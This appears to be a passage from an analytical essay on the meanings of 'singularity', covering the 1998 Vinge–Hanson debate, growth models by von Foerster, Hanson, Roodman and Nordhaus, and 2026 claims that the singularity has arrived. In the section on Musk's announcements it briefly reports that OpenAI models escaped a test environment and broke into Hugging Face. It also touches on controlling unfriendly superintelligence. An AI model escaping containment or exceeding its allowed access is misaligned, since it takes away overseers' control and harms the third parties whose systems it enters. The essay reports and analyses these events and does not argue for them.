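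Vinge did not answer it directly. He replied that Verticality was to him just "a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. This is a causal claim that could be false, although it sounds like a remark about his definition. He based it on an analogy. Natural selection tries out changes on living creatures, while people try out ideas in their heads and so adapt several orders of magnitude faster. Vinge thought that if computers can run such simulations faster than brains can, progress might look vertical to the people watching it. But superintelligence could arrive without such a speed-up, and a definition that required both would make that possibility easy to overlook.

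The word could also make two people seem to agree more than they did. Bostrom thought that nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) would not bring a singularity unless superintelligence came too, and Vinge said he agreed. But they expected rather different things. Bostrom expected progress to be very fast by the standards of the 1990s, though most products would not be made that way for several years. Vinge expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. Both could be right if a burst of progress came before a plateau. However, an investor would want to know which man to believe about the following thirty years, and both forecasts fit the phrase "no singularity".

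### A surge or a singularity

The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, ended his comment by saying he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had already explained what he thought would happen; without that explanation, the phrase might be just another proposal for a name.

More attacked two assumptions. One was that human-level artificial intelligence would quickly and almost automatically lead to superintelligence. He had no doubt that machines would reach the human level, and he granted that engineers could then speed them up. But a very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination, have to wait for experimental results, and need the cooperation of slower minds. He pointed out that human scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, had not yet worked out how to raise it. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years,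 decades or even centuries.

The other assumption was that once superintelligence existed, everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. More replied that a superintelligence would need money, factories and partners, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. He noted that firms had used computers for decades before reorganising well enough to show apparent gains in productivity.

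In 1993 Vinge had written about what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the awakening, and in 1998 he still expected a superfast transition. Without the words "surge" and "singularity", the two men still disagree about a sentence such as "within a year of the first machine that surpasses all human beings, the world's economy will have changed beyond recognition". Vinge thought something like this likely, while More thought it unlikely. More was attacking the speed of the change, so the disagreement also meets Chalmers's third condition. A second disagreement of the same kind is about how long it takes to get from a machine that equals people to one that far exceeds them. One of these intervals could be short and the other long.

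Part of the quarrel is nevertheless about what the word means. Max More thought that progress would not come close to the verticality "needed for a Singularity". Vinge did not require verticality, and he counted a soft takeoff as one way for the singularity to happen. If superhuman minds appear and slowly make the world harder to understand over forty years, More can say he was right to expect no singularity, and Vinge can say that one occurred. They would have to describe the change without using the word to see that More had forecast its speed better.

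Vinge accepted that he could be wrong about the speed of the transition. He called a slow one "ever so much safer" and hoped for it. He also imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why a singularity had never been possible. The essayist might appeal to "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", on which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount, so hardware a thousand times more powerful would bring only about ten of these gains. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had given no measure of how effective software is. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers went on writing out deterministic instructions, but he thought a singularity was likely if, within ten or fifteen years, they began to rely on unpredictable methods best described in biological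 terms.

The neural networks that now dominate artificial intelligence, which engineers train instead of programming rule by rule, fit his description fairly well. They are evidence against the essayist, but they do much less to settle the argument with More, who already expected machines to reach the human level and doubted only the claims about what would follow and how fast.

### From "unknowable" to timing

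In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" and that their best extrapolations ended in the unknowable. He compared people trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand people. In his comment, Hanson asked Vinge to take this back.

Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish apparently cannot think abstractly at all, while people can use language to describe an enormous range of things, including minds unlike their own. Theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems of this kind and much more restricted ones. On this view, a cleverer mind may be faster or hold more in memory, but people could still understand a good deal about it if someone explained it to them patiently. Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, with no point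 beyond which we can foresee nothing.

Vinge's reply distinguished a mild claim from a strong one. The mild claim was that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and harder to know about, which he thought "still very credible". The strong claim was that people could not understand superhuman minds at all. His intuition still favoured this, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson and that a more moderate view had come to seem more and more plausible to him. He suggested that perhaps only a small part of a superhuman mind would be self-aware, as he suspected was true of human minds. Such a creature might seem much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

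On 7 September Hanson said that Vinge had mostly satisfied him. He could hardly object to "qualitatively less understandable", and he now saw timing as the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would admit that if humanity's descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years, they might well create superhuman machines and a world very hard to imagine today. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected the machines within a few decades and the transformed world a few years later.

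Once the two men had clarified "unknowable", Hanson could turn from knowledge to the speed of progress. Vinge's analogy seemed to him to imply that faster processors, whether brains or computers, bring faster progress. Hanson raised two objections, measuring progress by the growth of world output. Progress had become far faster over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains had not. Computers then became far faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

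The programmer Hal Finney answered the same day. He suggested that computers might have to pass a threshold before they mattered, and that in 1998 they still added very little to humanity's total thinking power. If they kept improving, they would make up most of that total within a few decades. Hanson replied that, even so, total computing power would perhaps double every two years, or grow by about 41 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary for an economy, but he was not sure it was fast enough to match Vinge's scenario.

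Neither man won this exchange, but both were now arguing about evidence. Finney's threshold would explain why computers had made little difference so far, and evidence from the decades since 1998 could support or weaken it. The comparison with goldfish could not be tested in this way. Vinge kept his intuition, so some disagreement about understanding remained, but clarifying "unknowable" revealed a disagreement about speed that the word had hidden.

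### Whether "unknowable" ends inquiry

Several commentators thought the word had done harm. In a passage that both Broderick and Hanson quoted, Sandberg complained that many discussions end with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to the way believers end an inquiry by calling something the will of God. Hanson called "unknowable" a mental block that kept many smart people from thinking seriously past a certain point. He also asked Vinge to rebuke his own fans, who Hanson said regularly rebuked others for trying.

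A good claim can end an inquiry. Mathematicians stopped looking for a way to square the circle with ruler and compass after Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that there is none. Calling "singularity" a mental block is fair only if people stopped inquiring without a comparable reason. Vinge offered only an analogy and, by his own account, an intuition.

Bostrom gave a further reason to examine the claim. Taken literally, it means that people know little about the world after the singularity and cannot learn more. Nobody could then tell whether anything done beforehand would make the outcome better or worse, so there would be no point in trying to steer it. Bostrom thought people could predict some things with reasonable confidence. For instance, they might learn something from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, because the superintelligence would be able to shape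 the world to fit the values it was given. That forecast depends on the large assumption that the builders make no serious mistake in giving the machine its values, but people can investigate that assumption.

Finney compared people facing superhuman minds to insects living among people. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it behaves as if it had a simple model of the world in which large moving animals are dangerous, and this often saves it from being caught. Lice and cockroaches do very well around people because their simple models cover the few facts about people that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding the minds responsible.

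It is hard to say how much inquiry the word prevented. The people who complained about it had kept inquiring themselves, and Vinge, who used the word "unknowable", enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds. He called such speculation "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff were soft. The complaint is most convincing about readers who accepted Vinge's "unknowable" and, unlike him, did not speculate anyway.

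### Splitting the word

Sandberg responded to the confusion by sorting the meanings. Besides the Transcension, his 1998 list contained the Wall, beyond which nobody can predict much, and the Inflexion Point, at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. In his reply, Vinge accepted that people could reasonably use "singularity" in several ways, and said his own use covered only one form of progress and its consequences. In a chapter of the anthology edited by More and Vita-More (2013), Sandberg listed nine types and labelled each mathematical model of the singularity with the letters of the types it described.

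With these labels, Sandberg could point out that historical records of growth can count for or against accelerating change but probably cannot test an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. A chart of two centuries of steam engines and telephones, for example, contains no case of a machine redesigning itself. Anyone who cites such a chart as evidence for "the singularity" in general is also citing it for claims it does not bear on.

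Yudkowsky (2007) went further and separated a modest claim from a bold one within each of his three schools:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little change | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | To predict a mind one must be at least as smart as it is, so the future after smarter minds appear is absolutely unpredictable |
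| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make minds smarter still | Each improvement triggers on average more than one other of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it reaches physical limits |

The core claims support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, they may eventually produce minds smarter than human ones. Those minds could design better minds, and the result could well be stranger than anything people have experienced. But Yudkowsky thought the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was someone who extends Moore's law to 2099.

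Some invented figures illustrate the conflict. In 2007 a forecaster assumes that computing power will double every two years. By 2099 it will have doubled 46 times, making it about 70 trillion times greater. Suppose the first machine smarter than any human is built in 2040, with about thirty of those doublings still to come. A forecaster who makes the strong claim about smooth curves still expects them to take until 2099.

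In the strong version of the intelligence explosion, machines now do the designing. If they think a thousand times faster than human engineers and nothing else delays them, they need about 18 hours for work that used to take two years. They finish the remaining doublings in roughly three weeks, unless they reach a physical limit first, so the computing power forecast for 2099 arrives before the end of 2040 or never. In the strong version of the event horizon, neither forecast is justified, because both rest on guesses about what minds smarter than the forecaster will do. So a speaker contradicts himself if he uses Moore's law to date the singularity, an intelligence explosion to make it exciting, and the event horizon to avoid questions about the details, though each statement may sound reasonable on its own.

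These conflicts remain even without the schools' names. Whether the doublings would take three weeks or sixty years depends partly on whether factories and experiments would delay the machines, which More and Vinge disagreed about in 1998.

Yudkowsky did not accept every meaning of the word as a school of thought. He objected that many definitions lack separate premises and conclusions. For example, an old Extropian document had defined the singularity as the inflexion point, and he asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition. His objection to this example seems a little too quick, because an inflexion point has a definite consequence. If progress is fastest at some date and slows afterwards, anyone who goes on extending the earlier curve will overestimate later progress. But he is right that authors should argue for a claim as well as define a word.

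But dividing the topic can hide important connections, as *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) warns. This blog post divides the topic into three theses, one of which concerns an intelligence explosion and another the danger that the resulting machines would be unfriendly. People with fifty years to notice and correct hostile machines would be much safer than people with a weekend, so a debate about unfriendliness alone would miss how much the danger depends on the speed of the explosion.

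Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen commentators, had suggested a way to keep the connections. He would collect every scenario, including those with no singularity, and list the questions on which they differ. Each question becomes one axis of a matrix, and each cell holds one combination of answers. Bostrom's three components, each present or absent, would give eight cells. One contains Superintelligence and Verticality without Unpredictability, the case that divided the two historians. Another contains Superintelligence alone, which is close to More's surge. People can compare how likely the cells are, and work out how one answer affects another, without deciding which cells to call a "singularity". Vinge liked the idea and said a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell.

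### How a definition can direct research

Yudkowsky did not share Hanson's worry about fragmentation. "I don't see the problem," he wrote on 11 September 1998. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract for anyone to check, so people had to turn it into specific models with assumptions that others could challenge. He considered arguments between analogies basically unresolvable, while an argument about how a particular AI would develop was about real things. He reduced the debate over whether a singularity would occur to six topics: the progress of computing, the development of a self-improving "seed AI", the technology that superhuman minds might invent, methods of enhancing the brain, what cognitive science implies about the results, and how society would affect all of this.

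People can investigate every topic on this list without using the word "singularity", but Yudkowsky is unlikely to have drawn up the list without his own conception of it. Most of the topics concern minds and how to improve them. Someone who defined the singularity as accelerating change would have asked how fast firms adopt inventions and how long investment in research keeps yielding returns. So the choice of a definition, though neither true nor false, can lead one researcher to a question that another never asks. Sandberg's chapter provides some evidence that this difference matters. He found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and thought this might be the field's most important and hardest problem. Researchers who fit curves to records of population or economic output could continue for decades without working on it.

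Bostrom's later work probably offers the best example of a definition that directed research well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he says the book is not about exponential growth or the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the singularity. He took one of his three components from 1998, defined it separately, and spent most of the book on how a superintelligence might arise and whether people could control it. He did not have to show that Kurzweil or Vinge had misused "singularity". Readers who thought technological change was slowing down could still follow the argument, because it did not depend on exponential growth.

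Definitions can also lead people away from good questions, as Bostrom believed had happened when Unpredictability became part of the meaning of "singularity". Even a well-chosen definition only starts an inquiry. Hanson chose Vinge's concept in order to direct a discussion, but this did not work because the concept did not include the opinions about speed that he most wanted to test. His plan came closest to working in his message of 7 September, when he asked how the rate of progress depends on the speed of processors. He could have asked any economist that question without mentioning Vinge or the singularity.

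## Whether growth is heading for infinity

In 1998 Hanson wanted to know how the rate of progress depends on processor speed. A simpler question of the same kind is whether the growth rate of a single quantity, such as population or economic output, falls, stays the same or rises as the quantity gets larger. The answer determines whether the quantity can have a finite-time singularity, and historical records contain evidence about it.

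### The growth equation

Call the quantity x and measure time t in years. One equation covers all three answers:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε)

The left side is the amount x gains per year. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^ε. If ε = 0, the growth rate is always k, so growth is exponential. As x gets larger, the growth rate rises if ε is above 0 and falls if ε is below 0.

For ε above 0 and a starting value x0, the solution is

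x^(−ε) = x0^(−ε) − k·ε·t

The right side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(k·ε·x0^ε). The left side is 1 divided by a power of x, so it can approach zero only if x grows without limit.

Suppose x starts at 1 and k is 0.03, so that growth begins at 3 per cent a year in both cases below.

| x reaches | Years needed if ε = 0 | Years needed if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.1 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
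| 8 | 69.3 | 29.2 |
| 1,024 | 231 | 33.30 |
| infinity | never | 33.33 |

With ε = 0, every doubling takes 23.1 years. With ε = 1, the first doubling takes 16.7 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years.

Small values of ε are hard to detect. With ε = 0.1, x becomes infinite after 333 years, and after a century it has reached 35, compared with 20 under exponential growth. Rough historical estimates could easily hide that difference, so measuring ε requires a record that covers many doublings.

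Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, a possibility that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls important but neglected. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, growth keeps speeding up. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. A thousand of them take about 150 years, and x then has 302 digits. A chart that bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale is therefore not enough to show that a quantity is heading for infinity.

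### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which the University of Illinois physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans might be different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better and overcome more of the hazards that keep numbers down.

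They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population, and chose the power that best fitted 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. In the terms of the growth equation, ε is about 1.01, so this is very nearly the right-hand column of the table above. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was 7 per cent, which is small for figures that go back two thousand years. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was presumably a joke.

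They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Extended into the past, the formula absurdly put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Time magazine introduced von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction of the human race", but he was warning against letting the trend continue. The paper recommended cutting the birth rate by about half.

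| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2011 | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

The last figure is an approximation for 2026 from *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*, an article on the entertainment site TVOvermind. The site is a weak source, but the figure agrees with the eight billion that the United Nations marked in November 2022 plus four years of growth at a little under 1 per cent a year.

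For decades the forecast seemed to be doing well. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the date. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it fell behind around 1993. The accounts differ by only a year, and population estimates are not exact enough to decide between them.

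The growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. Under the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, so it should have risen from 1.7 per cent in 1968 to 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3 per cent in 1994. Actual growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent in 1968 and then declined, averaging about 1.5 per cent between 1987 and 1999. By about 1980 at the latest, the growth rate had stopped rising with population, which the formula required it to do. The population stayed above the formula's prediction for another decade or so only because it had already built up a lead. Umpleby was right about the size of the population in 1987, but the growth rate would have been a better test of the theory.

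The 1960 equation fit the data well, but it also determined the date less precisely than its margin of error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the curve themselves, shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well. The margin of five and a half years is meaningful only if the equation is right. But people had fewer children as they became richer and better educated, and the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

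### Growth in steps

*Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) suggested that the long acceleration of the world economy looked like a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time, rather than a single curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) tested this against 54 estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) covering two million years. In Hanson's preferred version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry dominates completely.

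A simpler version that adds up four exponentials missed the data by 1.8 per cent on average. The best hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster used, missed by 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004. This comparison favours steps over a single accelerating curve, but part of the exponentials' advantage comes from having eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three.

A better check is to fit the models to part of the data and compare their predictions with the rest. When fitted only to figures up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted growth by a factor of 35 over the twentieth century, close to the true factor of 37. The preferred version predicted only 22, because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

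Hanson then asked what would follow if another transition resembled the earlier ones. Hanson's preferred version gave a doubling time of about two weeks and put most dates for the transition between 2067 and 2120. These estimates rest on two or three past transitions, and another way of counting them gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed. In a revision of December 2000, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

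If the world economy reaches 2120 without a jump, that will count against the forecast, but we already have some evidence about the preferred version of the model. That version implies that growth should have reached about 5 per cent a year in 2000 and 5.5 per cent by 2020, so world output should have doubled in about 13 years. Output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The economy may still change to a faster mode, but it has not been speeding up as this version requires.

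### Roodman's model of world output

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve and added random shocks. These push the economy above or below its path, and each one affects everything that follows. A plague could delay an invention by centuries, for example. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found that ε, which he calls B, was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A doubling of the economy would therefore raise its growth rate by almost half.

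Roodman explains a positive ε in economic terms. When one farmer uses a better plough design, others can use it too, so doubling the number of workers, the tools and the stock of ideas more than doubles output. If some of that output goes into more workers, tools and ideas, growth leads to further growth. Economists usually get steady growth in their models by assuming that one input, such as the labour force, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman shows that when every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy usually either stagnates or explodes. In one pair of simulations, he changed the starting stocks of technology and capital by about a third of 1 per cent. One economy exploded around 1800, while the other never escaped poverty.

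Starting from the output of 2019, the fitted model gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite, and puts the chance that it never does at about one in 10⁶⁹. These odds assume that the equation is right, so they don't measure how likely the outcome really is, and Roodman himself says that the result "collides with the laws of physics". He suggests reading the extrapolation as a sign that output may increase enormously, most plausibly because of artificial intelligence, or that the economy may collapse if it destroys something it needs.

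The model can be checked before 2047. Without random shocks, the growth rate on such a curve is 1 divided by the product of 0.55 and the number of years left. For a curve that becomes infinite in 2047, that means growth of 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 and almost 9 per cent in 2026. Actual growth averaged 3.7 per cent between 2000 and 2019 and has since been closer to 3. Random shocks can explain some slow years, but each further decade of steady growth makes that explanation less convincing.

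Roodman acknowledges that output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, which he finds harder to explain than acceleration. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* suggests that population growth drove the historical acceleration. For most of history, people turned extra output into more children, who then had more ideas, but they no longer do so. If so, the exponent that fits the past twelve thousand years is a poor guide to the next thirty, unless something else drives acceleration as population growth once did.

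### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in recent American data that growth was about to accelerate. He thought rapid progress in computing would not be enough, because people cannot eat electronic output and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether computing speeds up growth depends on how easily firms can replace those things with computers and software. The figures below come from his 2017 draft of the paper.

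Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily computers can replace other inputs. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computers as computers get cheaper. If it is below 1, that share falls, and the inputs that improve slowly limit growth. In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is fixed and information technology improves by 10 per cent a year. Computers eventually do almost everything, including producing more computers, and growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

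In this example, the growth rate itself grows exponentially and eventually passes any given figure. Output grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. Nordhaus therefore had to stipulate what would count as a singularity, and he chose economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year. He then tested six implications.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result |
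|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of national income | Rises towards 100 per cent | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital compared with output | Rises faster and faster | Slowly falling since 1960 | Negative |
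| Information technology's share of all capital | Rises towards 100 per cent | Rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speeds up, if official figures miss the gains from computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Even the two positive results imply that the singularity is far away. If capital's share of income kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, roughly when growth passes 20 per cent a year in his example. The other trend would take more than a century.

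Nordhaus also tested consumer spending. If people spent a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fell fastest, the most productive industries would come to dominate the economy and raise average growth. In data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929, he mostly found the opposite, although the effect on growth was tiny.

The negative results are good evidence that no acceleration was under way in the United States by about 2014. The projected dates are much less reliable. Nordhaus got them by extending slow trends in a straight line, but the hypothesis he was testing is that such trends speed up. He called the projection "a primitive exercise". He also wanted a scoreboard that economists would keep up to date, and his data end before the current generation of AI systems.

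Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent growth allows a comparison with Roodman that doesn't depend on the word "singularity". A curve with Roodman's exponent that becomes infinite in 2047 passes 20 per cent growth around 2038, while Nordhaus's extrapolations reach it in 2100 or later. This is a substantive dispute, and national accounts will settle it. Roodman's median curve is wrong if growth in 2038 is still 3 per cent, and Nordhaus's straight-line extrapolations are wrong if it is 20 per cent.

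### Recent work

In the most sceptical of the recent papers, *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) doubt that productivity growth is even exponential. They found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. A productivity index that gains one point a year grows by 1 per cent when it stands at 100 but by only half a per cent at 200. Equal yearly gains correspond to ε = −1 in the growth equation. If the gains began to rise in proportion to the index, that would count against the finding.

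This contradicts Roodman's 0.55 less directly than it seems to. He measured total output, including the effect of a growing population, over twelve thousand years, while they measured productivity alone, in periods for which economists have the statistics. Both could be right, so anyone who claims that "growth is accelerating" needs to specify what is growing and over what period.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that generation time, the time needed to get from one improved system to the next, is the crucial factor in whether AI systems that help to improve AI could produce a real infinity. If each round of improvement takes at least six months, four years allow at most eight rounds, and the result is finite even if each round makes the system a million times better. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's half-serious calculation about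 computer speeds, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the total improvement becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same small amount. A minimum time for building and testing a new system would therefore rule out an infinity, but not very rapid growth.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes self-sustaining progress from an "intelligence explosion". Progress is self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to accelerate it without any growth in human labour or computing power from outside. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities become infinite in finite time, which is a much stricter condition than anything Good described. Self-sustaining acceleration would be remarkable even if capabilities never became infinite.

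*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) expresses the difference as thresholds. It adds up the ways in which growth feeds back on itself. A finite-time singularity is possible if the total exponent, which corresponds to 1 + ε, stays above 1 and no other constraint prevents it. If investors limit how much they lend and charge for it, capital grows at most exponentially, so there is no singularity. The paper proposes estimating the threshold from records of chip manufacturing, electricity supply and supply chains. Finding that any of these was a necessary input that could not keep up would be evidence against explosive growth, whatever the latest AI system could do.

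*From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that friction of this sort will be normal. According to the paper, growth rates in finite natural systems usually fall long before the singularity, making the curve S-shaped.

### What the date marks

Hanson's best hyperbola for world output went to infinity in 2004, when actual output was finite. We can know that a forecast of literally infinite output or population is false without checking any data. The claims worth testing are about ε, because observers can find out whether a named quantity grows faster as it gets larger, and for how long.

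The infinity is a property of the equation. A fitted date is the latest moment at which the equation could still describe the world. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) describes it as the limit of the model, not a countdown. The equation may fail much sooner, and it doesn't include what will make it fail. Von Foerster's formula stopped matching the population about 33 years before its fitted date, at around 5.6 billion people, because families became smaller. The formula would have given the same date if famine or war had ended the trend instead.

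An equation that must fail eventually can still be accurate for a long time. If world output followed Roodman's median curve from 2019 until 2042, five years before the curve reaches infinity, the economy would by then be about 23 times as large as in 2019 and growing by 36 per cent a year. The curve would not help anyone predict whether growth would then slow, stop or turn into a collapse.

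## Whether we are already in the singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). His claim is about the present, so people can compare it with what has already happened, unlike a forecast for 2045. It is false in the finite-time sense, because no quantity has become infinite, but Altman surely did not mean that. Testing the claim in each of the other three senses requires different evidence.

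### What the speakers meant

Altman did not define "singularity". He called the present "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table", and The Indian Express reports him as saying that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point. ABC News defined the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, though none of the remarks it quotes mention self-improvement. On the same day, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the threshold as AI that surpasses human beings. Readers came away with different ideas of what Altman had claimed, depending on which article they read.

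Altman had said much the same thing a year earlier, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The first half of that sentence uses the image of a prediction horizon. The second half is about machines that improve machines, since people in the field use "takeoff" to mean the moment when AI begins to improve itself, as Fortune (2025) explained. But Altman also wrote that AI tools were then only helping human researchers, which he called a "larval version" of self-improvement.

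Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, announced the singularity at least three times in 2026. The first was in January, in reply to the founder of the image generator Midjourney, who had said that AI had made him far more productive, according to Ziua News' *Elon Musk spune că "singularitatea" AI este deja atinsă* (2026). The second was in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The third was on 22 November, two days after Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Musk wrote "Welcome to the singularity". The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied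 that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. The proof was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* appeared a few days later.

A productive programmer, a break-in and a proof have little in common except that they impressed people. If the singularity is a threshold that the world crossed in January, it did not arrive with the proof in November.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In May 2026 he ended a Google event by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* quotes him as saying that, as he interprets the word, it "means the era that we're in". By that definition Altman's sentence is true but uninformative, because everyone alive is in the current era. The definition also fits badly with "foothills", which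 suggests that the singularity is still ahead. Hassabis used the phrase again in July, when Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* quoted his estimate that the impact could be "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". This estimate is a claim about the world. If the Industrial Revolution in Britain took about eighty years, his estimate would mean something ten times as large within about eight.

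Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed this kind of talk in an Axios interview published two days before Altman's podcast came out. He suggested that people who theorise about the singularity often do so to seem intellectually superior, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026). Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) quotes him calling predictions of human extinction "complete nonsense". His remark about people's motives is not evidence about whether the singularity is happening. In September Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) This does not contradict his earlier comments, because AGI is different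 from the singularity in all four senses of the word.

Altman made his clearest statement on 1 December, apparently without needing the word "singularity". ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he thought AI progress had accelerated sharply during 2026 and expected it to accelerate again in 2027.

### Two replies

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that as far as he knew none of these speakers had defined the word, and that nobody but him had asked them to. He then argued that the claim was false on any reading. The complaint and the argument are compatible, because a critic does not need to know which reading the speaker intended if the sentence is false on every reading anyone has offered.

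Marcus considered several definitions of the singularity. One of Kurzweil's descriptions is that people merge with AI through implants, which has not happened. Marcus argued that technology had not accelerated beyond human control, because people could still switch the systems off, and OpenAI staff had started the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He didn't think people had lost the ability to see into the future, but he gave little argument for this. To assess whether Good's ultraintelligent machine existed, he used a list from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier of ten things that an AI as good as the best human beings should be able to do. By his count, current systems could do at most two.

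The list works well as evidence that no machine yet meets Good's definition. An ultraintelligent machine must far surpass people at every intellectual activity, so a single failure rules a machine out, and Marcus would still be right if the count had since risen to nine. But an intelligence explosion could begin long before any machine met that definition, because a system that could not follow the plot of a film might still be able to design better AI systems.

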